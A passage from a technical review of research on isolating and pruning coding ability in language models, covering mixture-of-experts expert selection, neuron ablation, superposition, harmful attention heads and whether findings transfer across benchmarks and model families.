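| the quarter that C4 uses least often | 0.0 | 90.4 | 19.6 | 73.2 |
| the quarter with the smallest mean norm on C4 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 72.7 |

Removing the experts that the router selects least often on web text eliminates the model's coding ability, while scores on school mathematics and general questions fall by two points or less. In the last row, which serves as a control, the model loses the same number of experts and can still program. Coding must therefore depend on some of the experts that are rarely selected on web text. Scoring by mean norm keeps these experts because it ignores how often the router selects them.

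The role of these experts is less clear. C4 contains very little code because its makers discarded every page with a curly bracket. Scores also collapsed on competition mathematics, which is usually written in notation full of curly brackets, but not on school mathematics, which is mostly plain words and numbers. The experts may handle code-like notation more than programming as such. A score of exactly zero also suggests that the model may have stopped producing well-formed answers, as Llama did when it lost head L1H29 and printed only backticks.

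### Why keeping the most distinctive experts fails

Jha had expected to do better than REAP by comparing code with other text. The contrastive score starts from an expert's average contribution per token on a body of text $D$, counting tokens that never reach the expert as zero:

$$F_e(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D_e} g_e(x)\,\lVert f_e(x)\rVert,$$

where $D_e$ is the set of tokens in $D$ that the router sends to expert $e$. The score is the ratio of this contribution on the code-heavy text $T$ to that on general text $R$, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ as in selective pruning:

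$$\text{contrastive score} = \frac{F_e(T)}{F_e(R) + \varepsilon}.$$

When only the top half by this score was kept, the model got 20.1% on HumanEval+, which was lower even than when random halves were kept. On real problems it often got stuck repeating itself. An invented example with four experts, of which only two can be kept, shows what goes wrong.

| Expert | Contribution on code | Contribution on general text | Ratio |
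|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.02 |
| Q | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| S | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Selecting the experts with the largest contributions on code keeps P and Q, which supply 87% of the total, while selecting those with the highest ratios keeps R and Q, which supply 18%. Expert P makes most of the contribution on code, but it also does so on everything else, so its ratio is close to one and it is removed. Jha found that many of the experts discarded by the contrastive score likewise contributed a great deal to every kind of text, probably by handling things like syntax and formatting.

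Other models contain such experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B whose outputs reach extreme values, and the same three stood out on code, mathematics and web text. Removing them lowered the model's GSM8K score from 89.6% to 42.4%, while removing random experts made no difference. Removing ten such experts from DeepSeek-R1, out of more than 15,000, lowered its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, from 63.4% to zero. After random removal, the score was 62.4%. These experts would have unremarkable contrastive scores. Su and colleagues did not study Qwen3.6, so it is unknown whether Jha's contrastive model failed because it lost experts like these or because it lost many ordinary shared ones.

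Routing also shows heavy sharing across subjects. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on multiple-choice questions from nine subject areas. In each layer examined, two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight, whatever the subject. In two of the models, words such as "the" and "which" often went to these experts, while technical terms went to a varying set of others. The study did not cover programming.

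Jha then tried mixing the two kinds of score. One blend multiplies an expert's contribution on code by the share of its total contribution that code accounts for:

$$F_e(T) \times \frac{F_e(T)}{F_e(T) + F_e(R)}.$$

This blend would keep P and Q in the toy example. In the real model, with a quarter of the experts kept, it scored 47.0% on HumanEval+, compared with 78.7% for REAP, while using the ratio alone made the model collapse. A second blend, which combined the experts' ranks, failed a preliminary check of eight prompts. Jha interprets these results as a dose–response relationship, in which the model gets worse as the comparison with general text counts for more.

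The comparison is flawed because REAP and the blend differ in two ways. Only the blend compares against general text, and $F_e$ rises with how often the router picks an expert, which REAP ignores. Routing mass also depends on this frequency, and it also collapsed in this model at a quarter of the experts. Some of the blend's loss may therefore come from frequency rather than from the comparison with general text. Scoring experts by $F_e(T)$ alone would separate the two effects, but Jha did not test that score. The pure ratio's failure at half the experts is harder to attribute to frequency, since routing mass still scored 87.2% there.

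A later experiment is consistent with this. Jha rescored the experts on the intact model's own answers, which raised the quarter-size model's score from 78.7% to 81.7%. Reserving places for the experts that general text uses most raised it to 82.9%. The second gain is only two problems, but reserving those places at least did not harm coding.

Pochinkov and Schoots rank neurons by almost the same ratio, and it works reasonably well for them because they delete from the opposite end of the ranking. Removing coding from the toy layer would mean deleting R and Q and leaving P, while keeping only coding means deleting the low-ratio experts, including P. A high ratio identifies experts that are distinctive of code, but writing a program requires every expert that contributes to it, including those that also help to write a letter.

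### Removing and keeping experts in the same model

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, ran both tests on DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per expert layer. They ranked the experts by total gate weight, separately for coding, mathematics and science problems. The top 16 experts in a layer mostly differed between subjects, while the top 128 overlapped more.

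For the removal test, they deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one subject but not for the other two.

| Experts removed | Coding (%) | Mathematics (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3 | 77.1 | 70.9 |
| specific to coding | 55.7 | 78.7 | 71.7 |
| specific to mathematics | 65.3 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| specific to science | 61.1 | 79.3 | 59.1 |

The score in each subject drops most when that subject's own experts are removed. Dong and colleagues give no result for removing experts at random, but removing those specific to mathematics and science is a rough control, and it changed the coding score by only about two points. The coding experts are therefore specific to coding, but the model keeps 88% of its coding score without them.

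For the keep-only test, experts were ranked by their gate value multiplied by the length of their output vector, with more weight on the tokens that the experts changed most. Twenty-five sample problems with the model's own answers were enough to produce the ranking. With only the top 128 experts for coding kept in each layer, the model scored 61.1% on LiveCodeBench. It scored 42.5% with the top 64 and 21.0% with a random 128.

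Together, the two results show that coding depends on more than the experts distinctive to it. Those experts account for 7.6 points, and most of the score survives without them. The half of the experts that preserves coding must include many that mathematics or science also relies on, unless experts of little use to either can take their place.

### Can researchers measure an expert's importance directly?

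All these scores are proxies, because they measure what an expert adds to its layer, which may differ from what the model loses without it. Liu and colleagues compared each expert's total gated output with the change in the layer's output when that expert is removed and the router picks a substitute. The two measures usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to prune, and on at least 85% in the worst case. This supports the proxy within a single layer but doesn't show how much a change in that layer affects the final prediction.

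Jha tried to measure that effect. In each of 2,000 pairs of runs on the same text, Jha turned off a random half of the experts in the first run and the other half in the second. An expert's estimated importance was the average difference in loss between the runs without it and the runs with it. To check the estimates, Jha split the pairs into two groups and calculated importance separately for each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.05. On average, their lists of the 64 most important experts in a layer had 16.7 experts in common, compared with 16.0 expected by chance. A model pruned using these estimates produced broken text.

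Jha concludes that the effects of single experts are too diffuse to measure at any reasonable cost. The experiment was too small to show this, however. The model has 10,240 experts, and every pair of runs mixes the effects of all of them. Suppose that these effects simply add up and that nothing else introduces noise. With $N$ experts and $M$ pairs in each group, the two sets of estimates should then have a correlation of about

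$$\frac{1}{1 + N/M},$$

which is 0.09 for 10,240 experts and 1,000 pairs. The observed 0.05 is not far below that, so it would not be surprising even if some experts mattered much more than others. A correlation of 0.5 would take about 10,000 pairs in each group. Each run also used a model with a random half of its experts missing, which can solve only about a quarter of the HumanEval+ problems. An expert's importance in such a damaged model may differ from its importance in the intact one.

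Jha also tested whether the quarter-size model fails particular problems because they need deleted experts. Jha fed the intact model its own solutions and recorded how much of the gate weight went to experts that the pruned model lacks. This share was only 1.0 percentage point higher on problems the pruned model failed than on those it solved (range −0.7 to +2.6). On MBPP+ alone, the gap was 2.5 points, which is small but statistically significant. This suggests that deep pruning weakens the model in general more than it deletes the expert for a certain kind of problem. But averaging over all the tokens of a solution could hide an expert that matters at only one token.

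The overall share of gate weight is more informative than the gap. Between 49% and 60% of the gate weight on these solutions went to experts missing from the pruned model, which still solved 78.7% of HumanEval+. The deleted experts were used substantially on code, so the remaining experts must have taken over much of their function. Jha describes the experts removed from the half-size model as holding abilities that coding never uses. The results for the quarter-size model suggest that many deleted experts do contribute to coding but are replaceable.

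### Sub-models made of scattered weights

Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, applied the keep-only idea to models without experts. They used Wanda, an unstructured pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activations reaching it. They measured the activations on 128 text samples from the chosen domain, then set the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each layer to zero. Because this method selects individual weights rather than whole neurons or heads, the results cannot show which of those units coding needs.

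The coding sub-models kept most of the original models' coding ability. Gemma-7B's pass@10 score fell from 52.9% to 47.1%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 60.5% to 47.3%. Puccioni and colleagues also made a sub-model of CodeLlama-13B for each of four programming languages and tested each one on HumanEval in all four.

| Language of the calibration data | Python (%) | Java (%) | C++ (%) | JavaScript (%) |
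|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (not pruned) | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | 61.0 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | 60.2 |

Each sub-model is the best of the four at its own language. If the choice of calibration data made no difference and the results for the four languages were independent, this would happen once in 256 times. The margins over the next-best sub-model are only 0.9 to 4.4 points, which seems small for what Puccioni and colleagues call strong specificity. Pruning itself lowered each sub-model's score in its own language by at least 7 points. The Java sub-model still solves 56.1% of the Python problems. These are general coding models that are slightly better at one language, as one would expect if solving a problem takes the same abilities in all four. The smallest margin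 is between Python and JavaScript, which also shared neurons in the ablations by Yin and colleagues.

Puccioni and colleagues also claim to provide the first analytical evidence that tasks from different domains activate different regions of a model. They compared which weights survived in different sub-models of Gemma-7B using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the weights kept by at least one of two sub-models that only one of them keeps. It is 0 for identical sub-models and about 0.67 for two that each keep an independently chosen half of the weights. Two sub-models made with different mathematics datasets were closer to each other than a mathematics sub-model was to a translation one. The published comparison includes no coding sub-model, so it offers no direct evidence about where coding ability is located.

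"Regions" is also a misleading word for what they found. Wanda removes half the weights in every layer whatever the domain, so the sub-models can differ only in which scattered weights they keep. Many of these differences may involve weights close to the cut-off, which a small change in the data can push to either side and which may hardly matter to either task. To test this, one could take the intact model, set to zero only the weights that a coding sub-model keeps and a translation sub-model drops, and see whether coding suffers more than translation. The benchmark scores suggest that the domains share many of the weights they depend on. Commonsense reasoning scores were about the same whichever domain supplied the calibration data, and sub-models made for mathematics lost little of their coding ability.

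## Why are domain-specific parts hard to separate from general ones?

Code has much in common with mathematics and technical prose, so a model can use the same neurons for all three. A single neuron can also represent unrelated features from different domains. Some of the measured overlap comes from the text itself and would appear even in an untrained model. Some attention heads even seem to interfere with a task, so removing them raises the model's score on it.

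### Code shares skills with other domains

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman mapped which kinds of text depend on the same neurons in Mistral 7B. They used selective pruning with the Pile as the retain set and took 19 kinds of text in turn as the forget set. Each time, they deleted feed-forward neurons until next-token accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%, which took 3.4% of the neurons on average. They then measured accuracy on the other texts and on the exam questions of MMLU, subject by subject. These are some of the results for two of the forget sets, as percentages of the intact model's accuracy:

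| Measured on | Code neurons deleted | StackExchange neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 78 | 76 |
| GitHub files | 80 | 79 |
| StackExchange | 86 | 77 |
| Hacker News | 94 | 91 |
| ArXiv papers | 95 | 92 |
| Wikipedia | 98 | 96 |
| Biology | 99 | 98 |

Deleting the StackExchange neurons harms code at least as much as deleting the code neurons does, but deleting the code neurons harms StackExchange much less than it harms code. StackExchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and on many of them programmers post code and discuss it in English. Suppose half of its text behaves like code and half like the discussions on Hacker News. Deleting the code neurons should then leave StackExchange at about 86%, midway between 78% for code and 94% for Hacker News, and this matches the result. The half is a guess chosen to fit, but it shows why the effect is lopsided. Pruning has to damage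 performance on both code and prose to lower accuracy on such mixed text by 23%, so the StackExchange set probably contains neurons for code along with others.

In an even more lopsided case, deleting the neurons selected for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, while deleting those selected for the proceedings themselves cut it only to 78%. Both collections may contain text in languages other than English, which would explain why they are linked, but not why the link is so strong.

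The exam results are noisier. Without the code neurons, the model's score on abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original level, which Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman list among the method's failures. The rise is probably chance, because the test has only 100 four-choice questions. The scores are consistent with the intact model getting 28 right, barely better than guessing, and the pruned model getting five more. Formal logic fell to 80% of its original score, or about ten fewer correct answers, the largest fall in any subject. Deleting the StackExchange neurons lowered it to 78%, so code and formal logic may really share neurons.

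The link between code and mathematics has better support. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, compared the activity of neurons on code, English, Spanish and Chinese in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind of text, they silenced the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on it. The code and English groups had almost no neurons in common. Yet silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than silencing random neurons did. Silencing the English neurons lowered accuracy less than silencing the code neurons in every model.

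The lack of overlap between the lists is weak evidence of separate abilities, because the scoring method almost guarantees it. A neuron's shares of activity on the four kinds of text add up to one, so a neuron that is highly concentrated on code can't also be highly concentrated on English. Armstrong and colleagues made similar lists for four groups of academic subjects and also found little overlap, yet silencing one group's neurons hurt performance on the other groups too. The four kinds of text also didn't include mathematics, so a neuron used for both code and mathematics would count as specific to code.

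*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) also found that code and mathematics share neurons, but it found much clearer boundaries between other kinds of task. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four groups: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They paired each problem with one that differed in a single detail and had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference, and selected the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks from the same group shared 12.9% of these neurons, while two from different groups shared 3.0%. Disabling the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on the others in that group by 32.0%, but on tasks in other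 groups by only 3.0%.

Twin problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, help explain why this separation is so clean. A neuron that handles grammar or the layout of an answer does the same thing for both problems, so it gets a low score however important it is to the model. Han and colleagues disabled a neuron by replacing its activation with the one from the twin problem, which also leaves such general functions intact. The tasks required only a short continuation, whereas a program depends on general functions at every token.

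Methods that score neurons by total activity pick up these general functions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in the experts of six models by how much they contributed to each layer's output. They compared the top 6.25% for nine kinds of text, including code, mathematics, medicine and chat. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74% of their top neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On average, only 28 to 40% of a domain's top neurons were in no other domain's top set.

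Removing the top 10% of neurons for code took HumanEval scores to zero in all six models, including one that had solved 98% of the problems. Removing a random 10% never lowered any task's score by more than 16 points. The top neurons are therefore necessary for coding, but they include ones that code shares with other domains. Zhou and colleagues tested the damaged models only on programming, so the results don't show whether other abilities were also harmed. Some of the neurons may also reflect the form of the answer, since all the code samples called for written answers. For the same subject, the top neurons for written and multiple-choice answers overlapped by only 35%, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format.

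### One neuron can carry two features

Two domains can share a neuron even if they have no skill in common. Models represent properties of a text, called features, such as whether a line of code is inside a loop. When a model has more features than neurons, it can use the same neurons for several features, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a model has one neuron left for two features, "inside a loop" and "part of a date". The neuron could have an activation of 1 inside a loop, −1 in a date and 0 elsewhere, since neurons in models such as Llama can take negative values. Later layers can then treat positive values as loops and negative ones as dates. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and later layers detect neither.

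If each feature is independently present on a share $p$ of tokens, the model misses two features on a share $p^2$ of tokens, for an average squared error of $2p^2$. If it used the neuron for loops only, it would miss every date, for an average error of $p$. Sharing is better whenever

$$2p^2 < p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For features present on a tenth of tokens, the errors are 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 without. If the features never occur together, sharing causes no error. Features from different domains rarely occur together, so they are especially good candidates for sharing, which makes it harder to remove one domain without affecting others.

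Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to loops in code and to dates in the retain set. Deleting it removes the model's ability to track both. But selective pruning may not choose it. If loops are as common in code as dates are in the retain set, the neuron's mean absolute activation is the same on both datasets, so its score, the ratio of the two means, is 1. The model then keeps its ability to track loops.

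Real cases of superposition are harder to identify. Li and colleagues found two neurons in Gemma-2B that respond to both programming keywords and numbers. These could be examples, but each neuron could also carry a single feature that is useful in both domains, such as "part of a formal expression". In that case the domains share a skill, and no way of dividing up the layer would separate them. If the cause is superposition, a combination of neurons might separate the domains even though single neurons cannot.

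Some evidence suggests that such combinations exist. Li and colleagues recorded the activations of whole layers in Llama-3-8B at the last token of each prompt. In most layers, the average activation patterns for programming and mathematics problems were roughly at right angles to each other. However, activations at the last token may reflect how the two datasets phrase their prompts more than the skills involved. Armstrong and colleagues found similar evidence for academic subjects. A simple linear classifier could identify a question's subject group from the model's internal activity more than 85% of the time, yet none of the 939,008 neurons in their three models had over 60% of its activity in any one of the four groups.

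In the comparison of code with English, Spanish and Chinese, about 1% of neurons did pass that threshold. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Texts on biology and physics share much of their vocabulary and grammar, so learning from them changes the same weights, while code and Chinese use largely different tokens. They didn't train models on different data to test this. If they are right, code should be easier to separate from prose than one school subject is from another, but two programming languages with similar syntax should be hard to separate.

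### Overlap appears even in an untrained network

A selection method can also pick the same neurons for two kinds of text in a network that has learned nothing. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman repeated their selection on a network with Mistral's architecture but random weights. This network has no abilities to remove, so they only measured how much the top 1% of neurons overlapped for each pair of texts. Pairs with a high overlap in the trained model tended to have one in the untrained network too. Training generally lowered the overlap, but for similar texts, such as two collections of medical papers, it stayed the same or rose.

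Token frequencies can produce this pattern. Suppose a neuron with random weights has an activation of 0.9 on curly brackets and 0.3 on every other token, and brackets make up 1% of the Pile.

| Text | Share of brackets | Mean activation | Score relative to the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10% | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| StackExchange | 5% | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| Novels | 0% | 0.30 | 0.98 |

This neuron ranks fairly high for both code and StackExchange, and so will others that happen to respond to brackets. The ranking therefore selects many of the same neurons for both texts, even though the network has no programming ability.

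Overlap in a trained model is therefore evidence of shared skills only to the extent that it exceeds the overlap in an untrained one. Likewise, low overlap between code and novels may mean only that they contain different tokens. The control doesn't account for the ablation results, however. Deleting the StackExchange neurons lowers accuracy on code by 24%, so the trained model has lost something it had learned to do.

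Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman interpret the similarity as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that training builds on useful subnetworks already present in the random starting weights. Their experiment can't show this because they used a single new set of random weights instead of the ones Mistral's training started from, so no neuron in one network corresponds to a particular neuron in the other. Token frequencies are a simpler explanation for the similarity.

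Training checkpoints also suggest that the amount of overlap depends little on which neurons are involved. Zhou and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. After 20 billion tokens, samples from the same domain already shared 71% of their top neurons, compared with 21% for samples from different domains, and this gap then stayed almost constant. But the ranking of individual neurons changed a great deal, with a correlation of only 0.34 between the first and last checkpoints of the main training phase. Because the model had already trained on so many tokens by the first checkpoint, these results don't show how much of the pattern was present at the start of training.

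Other studies disagree on how much structure random networks contain. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) extracted features from the internal activity of Pythia models and scored how well short descriptions predicted where the features occurred. Trained and randomised models got similar scores. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applied a stricter test, requiring features to be coherent in meaning, and found no such features in random versions of three models. It attributes the little signal that remained to similar token vectors passing through random weights. Together, these results suggest that random networks preserve differences between tokens but contain little that depends on meaning.

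Han and colleagues also repeated their analysis on GPT-2, a trained model too weak to do their reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another, even though the tasks used the same words as before. Vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the boundaries in the larger models.

### Heads that hold a task back

The general parts discussed so far help several domains, and almost every task needs the universal heads. But a part can also help some tasks and hinder others. Nguyen and colleagues searched for attention heads whose removal improves a task in three models of about 3 billion parameters each. They removed each head in turn and kept the ten whose removal helped most on a set of practice problems. They then tried all 175 combinations of up to three of those ten heads and tested the best combination on new problems,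 of which there were 500 for MBPP.

| Model | Intact (%) | Heads removed (%) | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.8 | 53.0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4 | 62.2 | 9 |
| SmolLM3 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 8 |

Whether these gains are statistically significant depends on how many problems changed outcome, in either direction, when the heads were removed. A net gain of 26 is significant if fewer than about 176 changed, which seems likely, but a net gain of 9 is significant only if fewer than about 21 did, which is much less likely. Scores also rose on arithmetic and two language benchmarks in all three models, by as much as 13.1 points. Since all twelve results were gains, the effect is probably real, though some individual gains could be chance.

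The experiment doesn't show that the heads were used for some other task, because Nguyen and colleagues do not report whether each altered model got worse at other tasks. A score can also rise for trivial reasons. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top medical neurons from Qwen1.5-MoE, its score on 500 medical questions rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of them, and the pruned model answered "no" to 481. Similarly, an MBPP score could rise because the model makes fewer formatting mistakes.

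A part that harms performance in one domain does not necessarily belong to another. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) removed selected attention heads from StarCoder2, a family of models trained for code, while the models filled in missing pieces of Java files. This raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but accuracy collapsed when they removed too many heads. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing some of the most influential neurons in a single layer similarly improved performance on unfamiliar domains.

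Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how training could create a harmful head. Their theoretical model learns two tasks at once. The variables $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each randomly 1 or −1, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants.

| | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | $U, V, 0$ | $bV$ |
| Task B | $U, 0, W$ | $aU + cW$ |

Task B needs $U$, but in task A it is only a distraction. The model multiplies its three inputs by coefficients $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ and adds up the results. Its average squared errors on the two tasks are

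$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2.$$

The best values for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are $b$ and $c$. The best value for $w_0$ is 0 for task A and $a$ for task B, so training on both equally gives $a/2$. If $a$ is 2, training sets $w_0$ to 1 and the error on each task is 1.

The model has three heads, and each coefficient is the sum of their contributions. The errors depend only on these sums, so the heads could share $w_0$ equally, but training gives nearly all of it to one head. A head contributes $o\,v\tanh(qk)$ to a coefficient, where $o$, $v$, $q$ and $k$ are trainable numbers that start close to zero. Each grows at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three. If all four equal $u$, then $u$ grows at a rate proportional to $u^3$, so growth is very slow at first and then very fast.

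A small initial advantage therefore determines which head grows. With a growth rate of $u^3$, a head that starts at 0.10 shoots up at time 50, when a head that started at 0.08 has reached only 0.13. The first head then supplies the whole coefficient. Once the total is right, nothing pushes the second head to grow, and it stays near zero.

Each of the three inputs ends up in a random head in this way. The chance that the head with $U$ contains neither $V$ nor $W$ is $(2/3)^2$, or 4/9. Deleting that head changes $w_0$ from 1 to 0, so the error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. Task A never uses $W$, so deleting the head with $U$ removes all the error on task A whenever that head doesn't contain $V$, which has a chance of two thirds. In this model, a head that harms task A is not a sign of failed training, because the intact model has the lowest possible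 total error and deleting the head increases that total.

A real transformer may be able to avoid the conflict. The zeros in the toy model's input identify the task, but the model can't use them because its design keeps the three inputs from interacting. A language model can tell from a prompt that it should write code, and could learn to ignore $U$ in that case. The theory also assumes already separate features, noiseless data and very small starting weights. Nguyen and colleagues present it only as one possible mechanism. One way to test it would be to remove the heads whose removal improves performance on MBPP and look for a task that gets worse.

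### Shifting activations instead of deleting neurons

One way to deal with shared neurons is to remove only the others. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) ranked neurons by their influence on each of seven tasks, then excluded those that influenced all seven. It reports that in three models, suppressing a task's top remaining neurons lowered accuracy on that task and left the others largely unaffected. This method works for removing an ability but not for extracting one, as the failure of Jha's contrastive score showed. It also leaves intact whatever the shared neurons contribute to the target task.

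Neuron Adjust, from Li and colleagues, instead changes what a shared neuron does for one skill while preserving what it does for another. They run the model on examples of the skill to forget and the skill to keep, and record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's value before its activation function. Call these $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ for the skill to forget, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the skill to keep. When the model is in use and a neuron has the value $v$, the method estimates how likely that value would be under each skill, $p_f$ and $p_r$, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If $p_r$ is at least as large, the value stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, the method replaces it with

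$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

This moves the value into the normal range for the skill being kept. The minus sign also flips it to the other side of the mean, as an extra penalty. For example, if the aim is to forget code, a neuron's values might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics.

| Value | Chance of a change | New value |
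|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | nearly 100% | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 69% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0% | – |

The neuron still works normally on most mathematics, and on code it usually takes a value typical of mathematics, so deleting it would disrupt both.

Neuron Adjust did better than selective pruning at making a model forget code while keeping mathematics. In that test, the model had produced nonsense when selective pruning removed 0.01% of its neurons. Li and colleagues applied Neuron Adjust to between 0.5% and 3%, and adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill with little effect on MMLU. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which favours a method with a random element, but this can't explain the difference between usable text and nonsense.

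The comparison doesn't show that shared neurons caused the failure of selective pruning. Neuron Adjust also avoids setting any neuron to zero, so it would do less harm to the critical neurons whose deletion may have caused the collapse. Replacing each deleted neuron's activation with its average on mathematics would help separate the two explanations. If that worked as well as Neuron Adjust, the main problem would have been setting neurons to zero.

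Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, so it can also disrupt how the model processes text that belongs to neither skill. If a neuron has a value of 2.5 on a poem, the method shifts that value as if the poem were code. The method also works only where two skills give a neuron different values. When Li and colleagues used it to remove one human language at a time from Llama-3-8B, it worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. But removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also caused large losses in one or more other languages, which suggests that these languages share both neurons and the values those neurons take.

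## Do the findings hold on other datasets and other models?

The findings carry over fairly well between similar datasets but poorly between model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention heads that matter for one set of Python problems also matter for another, but in smaller Llama models they mostly don't. A method of choosing experts that works well in one model can work badly in another. Model size seems to matter less than model family, though few experiments vary one without the other.

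### From one coding benchmark to another

Bair and colleagues searched for coding heads on MBPP, then also tested the pruned Llama models on HumanEval. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 15.9 points on HumanEval and 11.7 points on MBPP. For mathematics, they searched on GSM8K, a set of word problems, and also tested on Arithmetic, a set of plain calculations. The table gives the share of its original score that each model lost.

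| Model | MBPP (searched) | HumanEval | GSM8K (searched) | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 23% | 52% | 71% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 8% | 62% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 6% | 69% | 4% |

In the largest model, the mathematics heads and the coding heads both transfer between datasets. The result for mathematics is stronger because its two datasets differ more. GSM8K requires a written solution, while Arithmetic only measures the probability the model assigns to given answers. MBPP and HumanEval both test the writing of short Python functions, so the coding heads might not matter for a large program or for C++.

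In the smaller models, the coding heads found on MBPP hardly transfer to HumanEval. Removing them lowers the HumanEval score by 4.0 points in the 3B model (about seven problems) and 2.0 points in the 1B model (about three problems), compared with 2.7 points when five random heads are removed from the 8B model. Some of the damage on MBPP may be due to overfitting, because the search picks the heads whose removal does the most harm on 100 MBPP problems, and the final test includes those same problems. The 1B model's mathematics heads don't transfer either. Separate searches on GSM8K and Arithmetic found no shared heads in that model, but found two in each of the 3B and 8B models.

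Removing a single attention head can affect two coding benchmarks very differently. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the head L0H23 lowers MBPP from 46.2% to 11.4% but HumanEval only from 51.2% to 47.5%. GSM8K falls by 2.9 points and MMLU by 0.3, so an experimenter who ran only MBPP, GSM8K and MMLU would take L0H23 for a coding head. In the 1B model, removing L0H29 lowers HumanEval to zero, while MBPP keeps nearly half its score. Bair and colleagues class both heads as universal because removing them also lowers scores on other tests. These heads may have more to do with the layout of the prompt, which differs between the two benchmarks, than with programming.

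### Heads that handle the format of a question

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, provides the clearest case of a search finding heads for a question format instead of a subject. Bair and colleagues looked for heads specific to each of the three subjects. In the two smaller Llama models, all three searches found the same one or two heads, and removing any one of them also ruined performance on MMLU.

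| | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | ARC Challenge (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, intact | 64.5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 46.2 |
| without L0H14 | 23.4 | 23.7 | 46.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, intact | 56.5 | 45.9 | 38.1 | 32.2 |
| without L0H22 | 26.0 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 31.4 |

Guessing would score 25% on WMDP and MMLU. If an experimenter had searched using only the biology questions and checked the result on code and mathematics, L0H14 would have looked like the location of dangerous biological knowledge.

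These heads, which Bair and colleagues call "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads, probably help the model pick a lettered option rather than recall knowledge. Removing them doesn't change scores on ARC Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. A likely reason is that MMLU and WMDP usually print lettered options and score the letter, while ARC Challenge usually scores the text of each answer. One of the universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B supports this reading because it shows the opposite pattern. Removing L1H31 lowers ARC Challenge from 55.2% to 22.4% and HellaSwag from 79.3% to 31.5%, but leaves MMLU at 67.8% and all three WMDP scores within half a point.

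A search on code can also return a format head. The published list of five coding heads for the 3B model includes L0H16, whose removal reduces the MMLU score to chance but lowers the MBPP score by only 2.2 points. MMLU fell by only one point in the reported tests, so L0H16 can't have been among the heads removed. Bair and colleagues presumably filtered it out.

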